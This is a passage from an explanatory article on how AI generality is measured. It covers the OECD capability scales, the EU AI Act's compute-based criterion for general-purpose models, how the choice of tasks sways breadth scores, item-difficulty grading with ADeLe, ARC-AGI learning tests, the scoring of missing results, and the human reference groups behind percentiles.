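The trade-off between breadth and readiness gives developers a reason to stay narrow. When a funding programme requires high readiness, applicants may be tempted to solve a simplified problem in one chosen domain. They can then truthfully report a high readiness level, but the solution may not work anywhere else.

### Nine abilities with five levels each

The OECD grades abilities instead of technologies. It published a first version of its nine scales in June 2025, in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. Three scales cover perceiving and acting in the physical world: vision, the handling of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, critical thinking (with metacognition), and learning and memory (with knowledge).

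On each scale, level 1 covers things that AI systems have long been able to do, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. A system earns a level if it reliably shows most of what the level describes. A higher level usually requires a wider ability. A system that is strong on many scales is also broader than one that is strong on a single scale.

The language scale combines six dimensions: command of meaning, the forms of language handled (such as speech and text), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. Its levels, shortened, are these:

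| Level | Language ability | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in written text, in one language, by rules that people wrote | Keyword search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language in the best-resourced languages, with limited knowledge and basic problem solving | Parsing sentences |
| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right, in a variety of languages and most forms, with some logic and social reasoning | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
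| 4 | Interprets context, with knowledge on the scale of the web, in all forms and a highly diverse set of languages | Dialogue |
| 5 | Handles style, tone and humour, learns continuously and picks up any language from little data | Describing videos, reasoning about live events |

In November 2024, the OECD rated Siri at a low level 2 and the most advanced language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, at roughly level 3. Experts sampled about half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field, including question answering, translation and dialogue. For each type, they looked at one or more major benchmarks and judged which level the tasks matched. They rated Siri lower because it had significant weaknesses in knowledge and reasoning, a poorer command of language than ChatGPT and a narrower range of languages. The language models had excellent access to knowledge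 but struggled with reasoning, subtle meanings and learning after training.

The OECD isn't entirely consistent about the language models. Elsewhere in its report, it places them at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, while *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, gives level 3. Such a small difference is unsurprising when experts have to summarise six dimensions in one number, and it is a reason not to read much into half a level.

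These levels are unrelated to the percentiles in the grid of Morris and colleagues, although Siri is at Level 2 in both. The two scales can rank the same products in opposite orders. The grid has Grammarly two rows above ChatGPT because it rates a narrow system only on its own task. On the OECD's language scale, a grammar tagger such as GECToR would almost certainly be below ChatGPT, however well it corrected essays, because it can't answer a question or hold a conversation. Similarly, text classification is a typical task for level 3, but a toxicity classifier that does nothing else lacks most of what the level requires.

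The problem-solving scale is the clearest example of what a single number can hide. It has four dimensions: the type of solution, the range of alternatives to consider, the complexity of the expert knowledge, and the difficulty of turning a situation into a well-defined problem. The OECD compares language models with symbolic planners, older programs that search for a sequence of actions from a given starting point to a goal. A delivery planner needs a formal list of the trucks, depots, parcels and permitted moves. With that list, it can find plans that no human dispatcher would find, but it can do nothing with an email from the dispatcher saying that two drivers are ill and the Leeds parcels are late.

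A language model can work directly from the email. The OECD therefore put language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language, but at about level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve, and called them brittle. It put the planners at level 2 overall and described them as superhuman in well-defined domains. Neither type of system was better at problem solving in every respect, and averaging the language models' two levels would have hidden the gap between them, which a buyer needed to know about.

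Two different systems can share a level. On the social interaction scale, ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are at level 2. ChatGPT has a strong memory for social information but no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems.

The ratings are now two years old and clearly understate current models' problem-solving ability. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar interactive puzzles are hard to reconcile with a level 1 rating. The OECD still presents the indicators as a beta version and plans to release the first full version after it has gathered feedback and developed a procedure for updates. A notice on Futurium, a European Commission website, lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the project's two priorities for 2026, but no revised ratings appear to have come out yet.

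The other priority, linking the scales to jobs, led to *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), which compares the level of ability that an occupation requires with the level that AI has reached. If a hypothetical job needs level 3 in language and level 4 in social interaction, and AI is at levels 3 and 2 respectively, the whole gap is in social interaction. A smaller gap means AI is closer to being able to do the work, although actual effects also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices. For this purpose, nine separate ratings are much more useful than one overall level of generality.

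### The legal line in the European Union

A regulator has to set a threshold for generality, because a legal duty either applies to a company or doesn't. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the provider of a general-purpose model has to supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This is close to the definition of generality used here, with a standard of performance ("competently") and a requirement of breadth ("wide range"), but the Act puts no number on either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject the idea of a task list as unfeasible, because such models have too many uses. They substitute a criterion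 that a company can check without testing any tasks:

1. The developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train the model.
2. The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

A total of 10²³ operations is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so 10²³ operations would train a model of this size on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output supports such a wide range of abilities.

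The criterion creates only a presumption, with exceptions for models that turn out narrower or broader than it suggests. Most of the guidelines' examples are large but narrow models, and nearly all of them assume 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

| Model | Operations | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model with broad training data | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
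| Text model without a wide range of abilities | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Enlarging or repairing images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Composing music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes, because it sings words | No |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Modelling the weather | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The image row is a little odd because the criterion mentions turning text into images, which a program that only enlarges photographs doesn't do, but this doesn't change the result.

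A toxicity classifier fails the criterion at any size because it produces scores, not language. The case is less clear for a grammar corrector built from a language model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning normally takes far less, so Grammarly very probably has no provider duties for its compact version of Llama.

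The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose the measure because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and it may consider benchmarks in future. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the draft set a lower threshold of 10²², so the final version presumes fewer models to be general-purpose. The Commission explains that the smaller models in its draft examples came from academic groups and non-profits, were for research only, and weren't typical of what the Act should cover. If developers learn to get the same breadth from less computation, a greater number of general models will fall below the threshold and be covered only through the exception.

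That exception means breadth still has to be judged, which the threshold was meant to avoid. To argue that a large model is narrow, a company has to show which tasks the model can do competently and that they don't amount to a wide range. The guidelines give examples of clear cases but no method for deciding borderline ones, such as a large model that transcribes, translates and summarises speech. They aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

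### Which scale for which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable scale | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Describing roughly how broad an AI agent is, for forecasts or policy | Levels G.0 to G.5 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | No test, and no rule for separating domains |
| Judging how far a technology can widen before it stops being a working product | Readiness charts of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Different layers for each technology, and no measure of quality |
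| Comparing AI abilities with those that a job requires | Nine indicators of the OECD | Expert ratings from November 2024 |
| Deciding whether a model's provider has duties under EU law | Two-part criterion and exceptions of the European Commission | Computation stands in for breadth |
| Comparing a system with skilled people while recording whether it is narrow or general | Two-axis grid of Morris and colleagues | Only two grades of breadth, and no agreed task set |
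| Choosing between a specialised tool and a language model for one job | None of these; test both on the same items | Gives no information about generality |

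## Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks can completely change a system's result on a scale. Suppose an evaluator counts the tasks on which a grammar checker at least matches the median skilled adult. If the tasks cover twenty kinds of writing error, such as missing articles, misplaced commas and verbs that don't agree with their subjects, the checker may pass almost all of them. If the list has one typical task from each of twenty occupations, the checker may pass only the proofreader's. The invented figures below also include a language model that is slightly worse at grammar than the checker.

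| Task set | Grammar checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty kinds of writing error | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Twenty occupations | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Both lists, every row with equal weight | 19 of 40 (48%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Both lists, all writing errors together weighing as much as one occupation | 9% | 61% |

The grammar checker looks broader than the language model on the first list and extremely narrow on the second. Merging the lists doesn't help much, because half of the tasks are then about grammar and the checker seems to handle nearly half of the merged list. In the last row, the twenty kinds of error together count as much as one occupation, and the checker's breadth falls to 9%. An evaluator therefore has to justify the weights as well as the list.

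Real results vary as widely. The figures AGI Society collected for GPT-6 Astra include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of work tasks. Percentages from different tests aren't on a common scale, but someone who had seen only the first result would have a very different picture of the model from someone who had seen only the second.

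Evaluators are less likely to favour one system if they derive the task set from something other than the systems. They can start from a theory of human abilities, the demands of individual test items, or the work that people value.

### Ten domains from human psychology

Psychologists have given people mental tests for more than a century and analysed which results tend to go together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of this work, divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and those into many narrow ones, such as induction. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from this theory. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it in ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

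| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests for storing memories include summarising the end of a novel that the user shared the day before. Neither model could do such tasks to any useful extent. Both models lost points for retrieval because they often made up facts.

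The ten domains have equal weight, but the parts within each domain can have different weights. English usage, which includes finding typos, is worth 3 points, speech recognition 4, and planning only 1. A perfect grammar checker would earn 3 points and almost nothing else, and a perfect transcription program would earn 4. Perspective would probably score zero, because no part of the list covers abusive comments. GPT-4 earned 1 point for English usage, so the grammar checker would beat it there by 2 points but lose overall by about 24.

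Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, but accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the capability profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter average that makes such imbalances visible.

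The framework specifies tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, which keeps the framework from going out of date when models master a particular benchmark. But two graders may choose different tests and reach different totals, so a difference of a few points between systems means little unless the same people graded both in the same way.

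In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the score of 57 describes a model from 2025. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles suggest that it would score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, but they don't show how it would score on long-term memory. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the framework's creators, put the chance of a total score of at least 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

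A list based on human psychology makes sense for comparing machines with people, and Burnell and colleagues also use ten cognitive faculties in their 2026 framework. Such a list makes less sense for describing what is hard for machines. For example, a timed mental arithmetic test is informative about a person but not about a machine.

### Grading the demands of each item

Two tests of the same ability can differ greatly in difficulty. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that one model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others. An evaluator who puts "reasoning" on the task list therefore still has to decide which tests to use and how difficult they should be.

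*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that grades the difficulty of individual test items. Difficulty here means how demanding an item is, judged without looking at how any system performs on it. Each item gets 18 numbers. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for features that make any item harder, namely how unusual it is and how long a competent person would need for it.

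A rubric for each dimension describes the levels from 0 (the item doesn't need this at all) to 5 and above, with three example items per level. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This item might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Length has its own rubric because test makers can easily raise the failure rate by making items longer. If they combine ten simple additions into one item and require every answer to be right, more systems will fail, but the item needs no more mathematical ability than a single addition.

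Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics, because having people grade every item would be very expensive. To check the grades, they asked five people to agree on grades for a sample of items. The correlation between these grades and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

To measure a model's ability on one dimension, they sort the items by their level on that dimension. At each level, they leave out any item that has a higher demand on another dimension, since the model might fail it for that reason. Then they plot the model's success rate against difficulty, which gives an agent characteristic curve, and fit an S-shaped function to it:

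$$P(\text{success at level } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-a)}}$$

Here *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability. When *d* equals *a*, the probability is one half, so a model's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half of the items right. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and succeeded more often on easier items than on harder ones.

This ability score depends much less on the choice of items than an average score does. Llama got 62% of the natural science items right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that its accuracy would fall below 40% if they repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times. Its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's ability score either, whereas many older statistical methods estimate difficulty and ability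 from the results of a whole group of test takers.

If we know an item's demands, we can also predict whether a model will succeed on it. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the items' demand levels. They judged the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

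The simple predictor averaged 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks, but it reached only 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. It also took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the simple predictor took four seconds on a laptop. Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o in the version that *Nature* published in 2026.

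These results are good evidence that the rubrics measure real differences in difficulty, but the choice of tasks still matters. The items came from benchmarks in recent conference proceedings, and most of them needed no social or spatial understanding. The curves for understanding other minds are based on only about 300 items, so estimates of those abilities are much less certain than the ones for knowledge. The best of the 15 models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so newer models will need harder items, which evaluators can add without regrading the old ones.

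The rubrics also expose tests with misleading names. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other dimensions. A system with sound logic could therefore fail it for lack of knowledge.

A toxicity classifier or grammar checker couldn't answer most of ADeLe's 16,108 questions, so ADeLe can't produce a full profile of either. But an evaluator could rate the demands of the items in the tool's own task in the same way. A grammar checker might match a language model at correcting subject-verb agreement but do worse when the right correction depends on what the writer meant two paragraphs earlier. A single average over all the sentences would hide this difference and would change with the share of difficult sentences.

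### Starting from the work people value

Lists of occupational tasks have an obvious attraction for anyone interested in the effects of AI, and OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work. The difficulty is again the weights. Suppose a forum moderator spends a 40-hour week like this:

| Task | Hours | Can a toxicity classifier do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging abusive comments | 24 | Yes |
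| Answering complaints | 8 | No |
| Settling disputes between members | 4 | No |
| Revising the forum's rules | 4 | No |

The classifier covers one task in four, or 25%, but 60% if tasks are weighted by the hours they take. Weighting by hours is sensible for a forum owner who wants to know how much labour the tool would save, but it is a poor way to measure generality. If the forum attracted more abuse and flagging took up 32 hours of a longer week, the classifier would seem more general even though its software had not changed.

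Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value from their definition of AGI because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate a great deal of it. Evaluators who want to measure the range of work a system can do should probably give each kind of task equal weight and publish figures for hours or wages separately.

Occupational lists can also show what other task sets leave out. ADeLe grew out of an earlier rubric by Tolan and colleagues, which recorded only whether a task needed each of 14 abilities. According to Zhou and colleagues, the earlier rubric was designed for tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases as well as AI benchmarks. Few test items in ADeLe's collection need social understanding. If many jobs do, a high average score across the collection is weak evidence of how well a system would perform in those jobs.

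### What a finite list can represent

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks such as ImageNet, for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, for understanding language, to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Researchers treated high scores on the benchmarks as progress towards general vision or language ability, although each benchmark was a particular collection put together by particular people.

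The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff complained that researchers had spent years building better classifiers for two popular datasets, one of irises and one of mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. A task can therefore be easy to score and widely used without representing anything specialists in the subject need.

The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet this objection. Raji and colleagues say they would expect a real test of general ability to choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities, and the ten domains come from such a theory. But a score of 100 would still mean mastery of only the listed tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the list excludes physical skills, that its examples are in English, and that its knowledge questions cover only some subjects.

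Raji and colleagues don't reject benchmarks altogether. They accept tightly scoped tests, such as those for speech recognition and translation, where people can check whether the test resembles the practical job. This leaves room for measuring breadth within a stated limit. Suppose an evaluator has a list of 2,000 office tasks, draws 50 at random, and finds that a system reaches the standard on 30. The best estimate for the whole list is 60%, with an approximate 95% margin of error of

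$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points either way. Fifty tasks can represent 2,000 because every task on the list had the same chance of selection. Nobody can make this calculation for "everything", since there is no complete list to draw from. The result also doesn't apply to tasks outside the 2,000, however large the sample is.

The evaluator must also be clear about what a pass means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score supports a conclusion about ability only together with assumptions about how the two are related. If a question requires both addition and subtraction, for example, the evaluator can't tell from a wrong answer which skill is missing. Averaging over all questions assumes that each is equally informative. Other statistical models give some questions more weight,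 so they can produce different ability estimates for two systems with the same average. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish these assumptions along with the results.

A short list of tasks can still be useful if its makers commit in advance to how they will judge the results. According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

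### Testing whether a system can learn

Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or training the system on unlimited examples. That skill is therefore poor evidence of how the system would cope with a task that nobody had prepared it for. In contrast, a person who plays chess very well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing how to play.

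Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems reach the same skill on the same new tasks, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent. Tasks count for more if they differ greatly from anything the system has encountered before. On this view, a longer list of familiar tasks isn't a better test of intelligence, because developers can give a system the knowledge or training it needs for each one.

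A serious objection to the task counts discussed so far is that a system can pass many tests without being general. Perspective's skill at scoring toxicity came from 38 million labelled records, and a company with enough money could train a separate classifier for each of a hundred tasks and sell them as one product. That product would pass a hundred tests and fail one on a new task. A language model's scores may also overstate its generality, because its training text may contain questions very similar to those in a test. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones to see whether the score drops.

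Chollet's remedy was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the test taker must work out from a few examples. Its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, was almost impossible for the leading models of early 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8% with the standard test software. Astra scored the 62.7% mentioned earlier with the same software.

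ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. This is much better evidence of learning than a high score on familiar questions. But ARC Prize doesn't regard success on the test as proof of AGI, because the games are limited in scope and the same action always has the same effect (R&D World also reports this caution). For Chollet, only learning across a broad range of tasks would be enough.

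Tools that take no instructions have zero ability to acquire a new task in use, however good they are at their original one. Suppose a film forum wants to flag comments that give away the ending. Its staff can explain this to a language model in one sentence and add five examples, but they have no way to explain it to Perspective.

Jigsaw's engineers could have labelled thousands of spoilers and trained a new classifier, but then they would have done most of the adapting. Similarly, the older Alexa gained a new skill when a developer wrote one. An evaluator has to decide whether to test the tool alone or the tool together with its developers, and apply the same rule to every system. If the classifier's developers can retrain it, the language model's developers should be allowed to fine-tune their model on the same spoilers. The evaluator can then compare how many labelled examples each system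 needs to reach the standard.

That comparison would still slightly overstate how efficiently the language model learns. The model may need only five examples because it has already been trained on a lot of text about films and spoilers, which Chollet would count as prior experience. Few-shot performance shows how easily a user can give a system a new task, which matters in practice, but it isn't a pure measure of learning efficiency.

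Chollet accepts that a task score is the right measure when people only want the system to do the task as specified. Tests of how well a system learns become important when the job is likely to change, or when somebody claims that the system is general.

### Tests that a tool cannot take

Any task set broad enough to measure generality will contain many tests that a specialised tool can't take. In section one's invented example, a toxicity classifier scored 82 at flagging comments and produced no output on the other three tasks, while a language model scored 76, 71, 80 and 66 on the four tasks. The evaluator can treat the classifier's three missing results in several ways.

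| Treatment of missing results | Toxicity classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | Average 20.5 | Average 73.3 |
| Leave them out | Average 82 | Average 73.3 |
| Report coverage separately | Takes 1 of 4 tests; 82 on the shared task | Takes 4 of 4 tests; 76 on the shared task |

The classifier looks incompetent if the tasks it can't take are scored as zero, although it is better than the language model at the only task it was built for. Its average also depends mainly on how many tasks are on the list. Adding six more that it can't take lowers the average from 20.5 to 8.2.

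Leaving the results out has the opposite fault, because the system that attempts the fewest tasks can score highest. The classifier's average stays at 82 however many tasks the evaluator adds. The two averages also cover different tasks, and the language model loses several points for a weak result on device commands, which the classifier never attempted.

Reporting performance and coverage separately avoids both faults, because readers can see the classifier's lead on the shared task and how few of the tests it can take. However, high coverage doesn't show that a system is general, since it can attempt every test and fail them all.

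How to treat a missing result therefore depends on what is being measured. When measuring generality, evaluators should count it as a failure to reach the standard, because a tool that can't attempt a task can't do it well enough. When comparing performance, they should use only tasks that both systems can attempt. They should report coverage alongside both figures so that readers can tell whether a tool failed a test or couldn't take it.

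The choice of tasks can change a general system's score considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27 out of 100, with zero for vision and for hearing because the version they assessed could neither see nor hear. Without those two domains, GPT-4's score would rise from 27% to 34% (27 out of 80) and GPT-5's from 57% to 59% (47 out of 80), so the gap between them would shrink from 30 percentage points to 25. Zero is the right score if the question is whether GPT-4 matches an educated adult, since most adults can see and hear. A company that only wants to process text would learn more from the scores without vision and hearing.

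That figure still includes some tests that GPT-4 couldn't take. Eight of the ten points for working memory are for tasks that involve sounds, images or both. If the evaluator leaves those out too, GPT-4 scores 27 out of 72, or 38%. Its score rises with each exclusion although its abilities stay the same, which is a good reason to publish the list of exclusions with the result.

It isn't always obvious whether a system has taken a test. Perspective will return a toxicity score for a mathematics question, but the score isn't an attempt at an answer. Two old OpenAI models in the study by Zhou and colleagues, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the question instead of answering it. Their accuracy was 10% and 16%, but those figures don't show how many of the errors came from lack of knowledge and how many from failure to follow the instruction. A workable rule is to count a test as taken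 if the output has a form that could be correct, and to record everything else as "no usable output".

A result can also be missing because of the evaluator. If a voice assistant accepts speech but the evaluator has only typed questions, or if the company refuses access, the right entry is "not tested". Scoring it as zero would count a gap in the evaluation as a weakness of the product.

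## Setting the human reference and fair test conditions

A score of 81 out of 100 on an editing test means little until people have taken the same test. The simplest way to use their results is to count how many of them the system beat. If *n* people took the test, *L* of them scored lower than the system and *E* scored exactly the same, the system's percentile is

$$100 \times \frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}E}{n}$$

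Suppose 200 professional editors correct the same essays as a grammar checker. The checker beats 168 of them and ties with none, which puts it at the 84th percentile. A different 200 editors would have given a slightly different result, so the figure needs a margin of error. The formula used for the sample of office tasks gives a 95% interval of about 79 to 89. The whole interval is below 90, where the Expert level of the two-axis grid starts, so the checker is only Competent. If it had beaten 42 out of 50 editors, its percentile would also have been 84, but the interval would have run from about 74 to 94, and the evaluator couldn't have ruled out Expert.

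The same checker might beat 97% of unselected adults, since most of them have never edited professionally. That would put it well above the Expert line, even though its corrections were the same.

The interval of 79 to 89 is calculated as if the checker's own score were exact, but other essays would have produced a different score. Suppose that a score of 79 would have beaten only 150 of the editors and a score of 83 would have beaten 182. A two-point change would then put the checker at either the 75th percentile or the 91st. Percentiles are this sensitive wherever many people have similar scores, so an evaluator may need more essays as well as more editors. NIST used the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to illustrate generalised linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation together. In many cases, the mixed models quantify the uncertainty of a score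 more precisely than current methods do.

Testing for the top levels requires a large sample of people. Even if the checker beat every editor in the sample, the evaluator would need 299 editors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all editors would beat it (0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05). An evaluator cannot show from any sample that a system is better than all humans.

Counting ties as half is a convention, and it matters when many people reach the top score. GPT-4 got the highest grade, 5 out of 5, in Advanced Placement Biology, an American exam for school students. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put this at the 85th percentile because 15% of test-takers also got a 5. Counting half of the ties would give 92.5, and counting all of them would give 100. The same grade could therefore count as Competent, Expert or Virtuoso on the grid's thresholds. The exam can't separate the best test-takers,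 so harder questions would help more than a better formula.

### How the reference group moves a percentile

The best-documented example of a misleading percentile also involves GPT-4. The model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, an American licensing exam for lawyers. OpenAI put this at around the 90th percentile, although the examiners don't publish percentiles. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) traced the figure as far as he could and found that it matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez also estimated where the same score would fall in other groups.

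| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | – | – |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 48th (45th in his table) | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 would rate as Expert in the top row and just short of Competent in the bottom one. For law, the grid's skilled adults are surely the people who passed. Martínez had to assume that scores are normally distributed, so his percentiles are estimates too, and he doubts how the essays were graded. But these uncertainties are small compared with a difference of more than 40 points. The breakdown also matters to anyone who wants the model to write, because essays make up half of the exam and 85% of the successful candidates wrote better ones than GPT-4.

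### The protocol of Burnell and colleagues

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out how to make such comparisons for a whole range of abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. The protocol has three stages:

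1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms, and present the ten results as a profile with their uncertainty.

Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores, and some should be easy for people but hard for AI. Burnell and colleagues want the test items kept private, so that no system can have trained on them, and an independent body to audit both the tasks and the results. Testing under the same conditions means giving every test-taker the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools.

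They name three sources of uncertainty: poor or monotonous tasks, tasks that don't measure the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's answers. The five-point margin in the editing example covers only chance differences in which editors took part, so it accounts for none of these.

A system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work. But scoring above the median on all ten is a much higher standard than matching an average person. Only one person in 1,024 would meet it if people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, or one in eleven if the scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties.

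Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with hypothetical systems and don't rate any real ones. Many of the tests the protocol needs didn't exist yet, so they launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where the gaps were largest. A specialised tool would hardly show up in such a profile. A tool that only produces grammatical sentences, for example, would have one of several abilities under text generation, which is only part of one faculty.

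### Educated adults or skilled adults

Burnell and colleagues propose a human sample of demographically representative adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge people gain through schooling and adult life. The invented percentiles below show where it matters whether the comparison is with this group or with the grid's skilled adults.

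| Task | Among educated adults | Among adults with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging toxic comments | 60th | 57th |
| Correcting essays | 95th | 84th |
| Translating Japanese into English | 99th | 30th |

Nearly everyone can recognise an insult, so the two groups give similar results for toxic comments. But very few educated adults worldwide can translate Japanese into English, so a poor translation program beats almost all of them, even though a publisher would never choose it over a human translator.

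A broad sample of people suits abilities everybody has, such as attention and memory, and keeps the reference group the same across the profile. For a special skill, though, a percentile in that sample mostly reflects how rare the skill is. Skilled adults are a better reference for deciding whether a tool can do a professional's job, but each task then has its own reference group, and the 84th percentile among editors isn't the same achievement as the 84th among casual chess players. Evaluators should use skilled adults when comparing a narrow tool with a general system on the tool's own job. When measuring breadth, they should use one broad group for the common abilities and name the group next to every percentile.

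Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the world's population as the reference. Since nobody can test a fair sample of humanity, they use language models to estimate how it would perform. Each model receives a test question, a description of the people who answered it and the share who got it right. It then predicts what share of a larger population would get it right.

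They checked the method by asking models to predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a collection of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own results differed from the full sample's by about seven. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the errors rose to between 12 and 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on the more varied test. Extrapolating from one sample to all of humanity is also a far larger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to its own sample, and nobody can check it in the same way.

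### Recruiting and testing people

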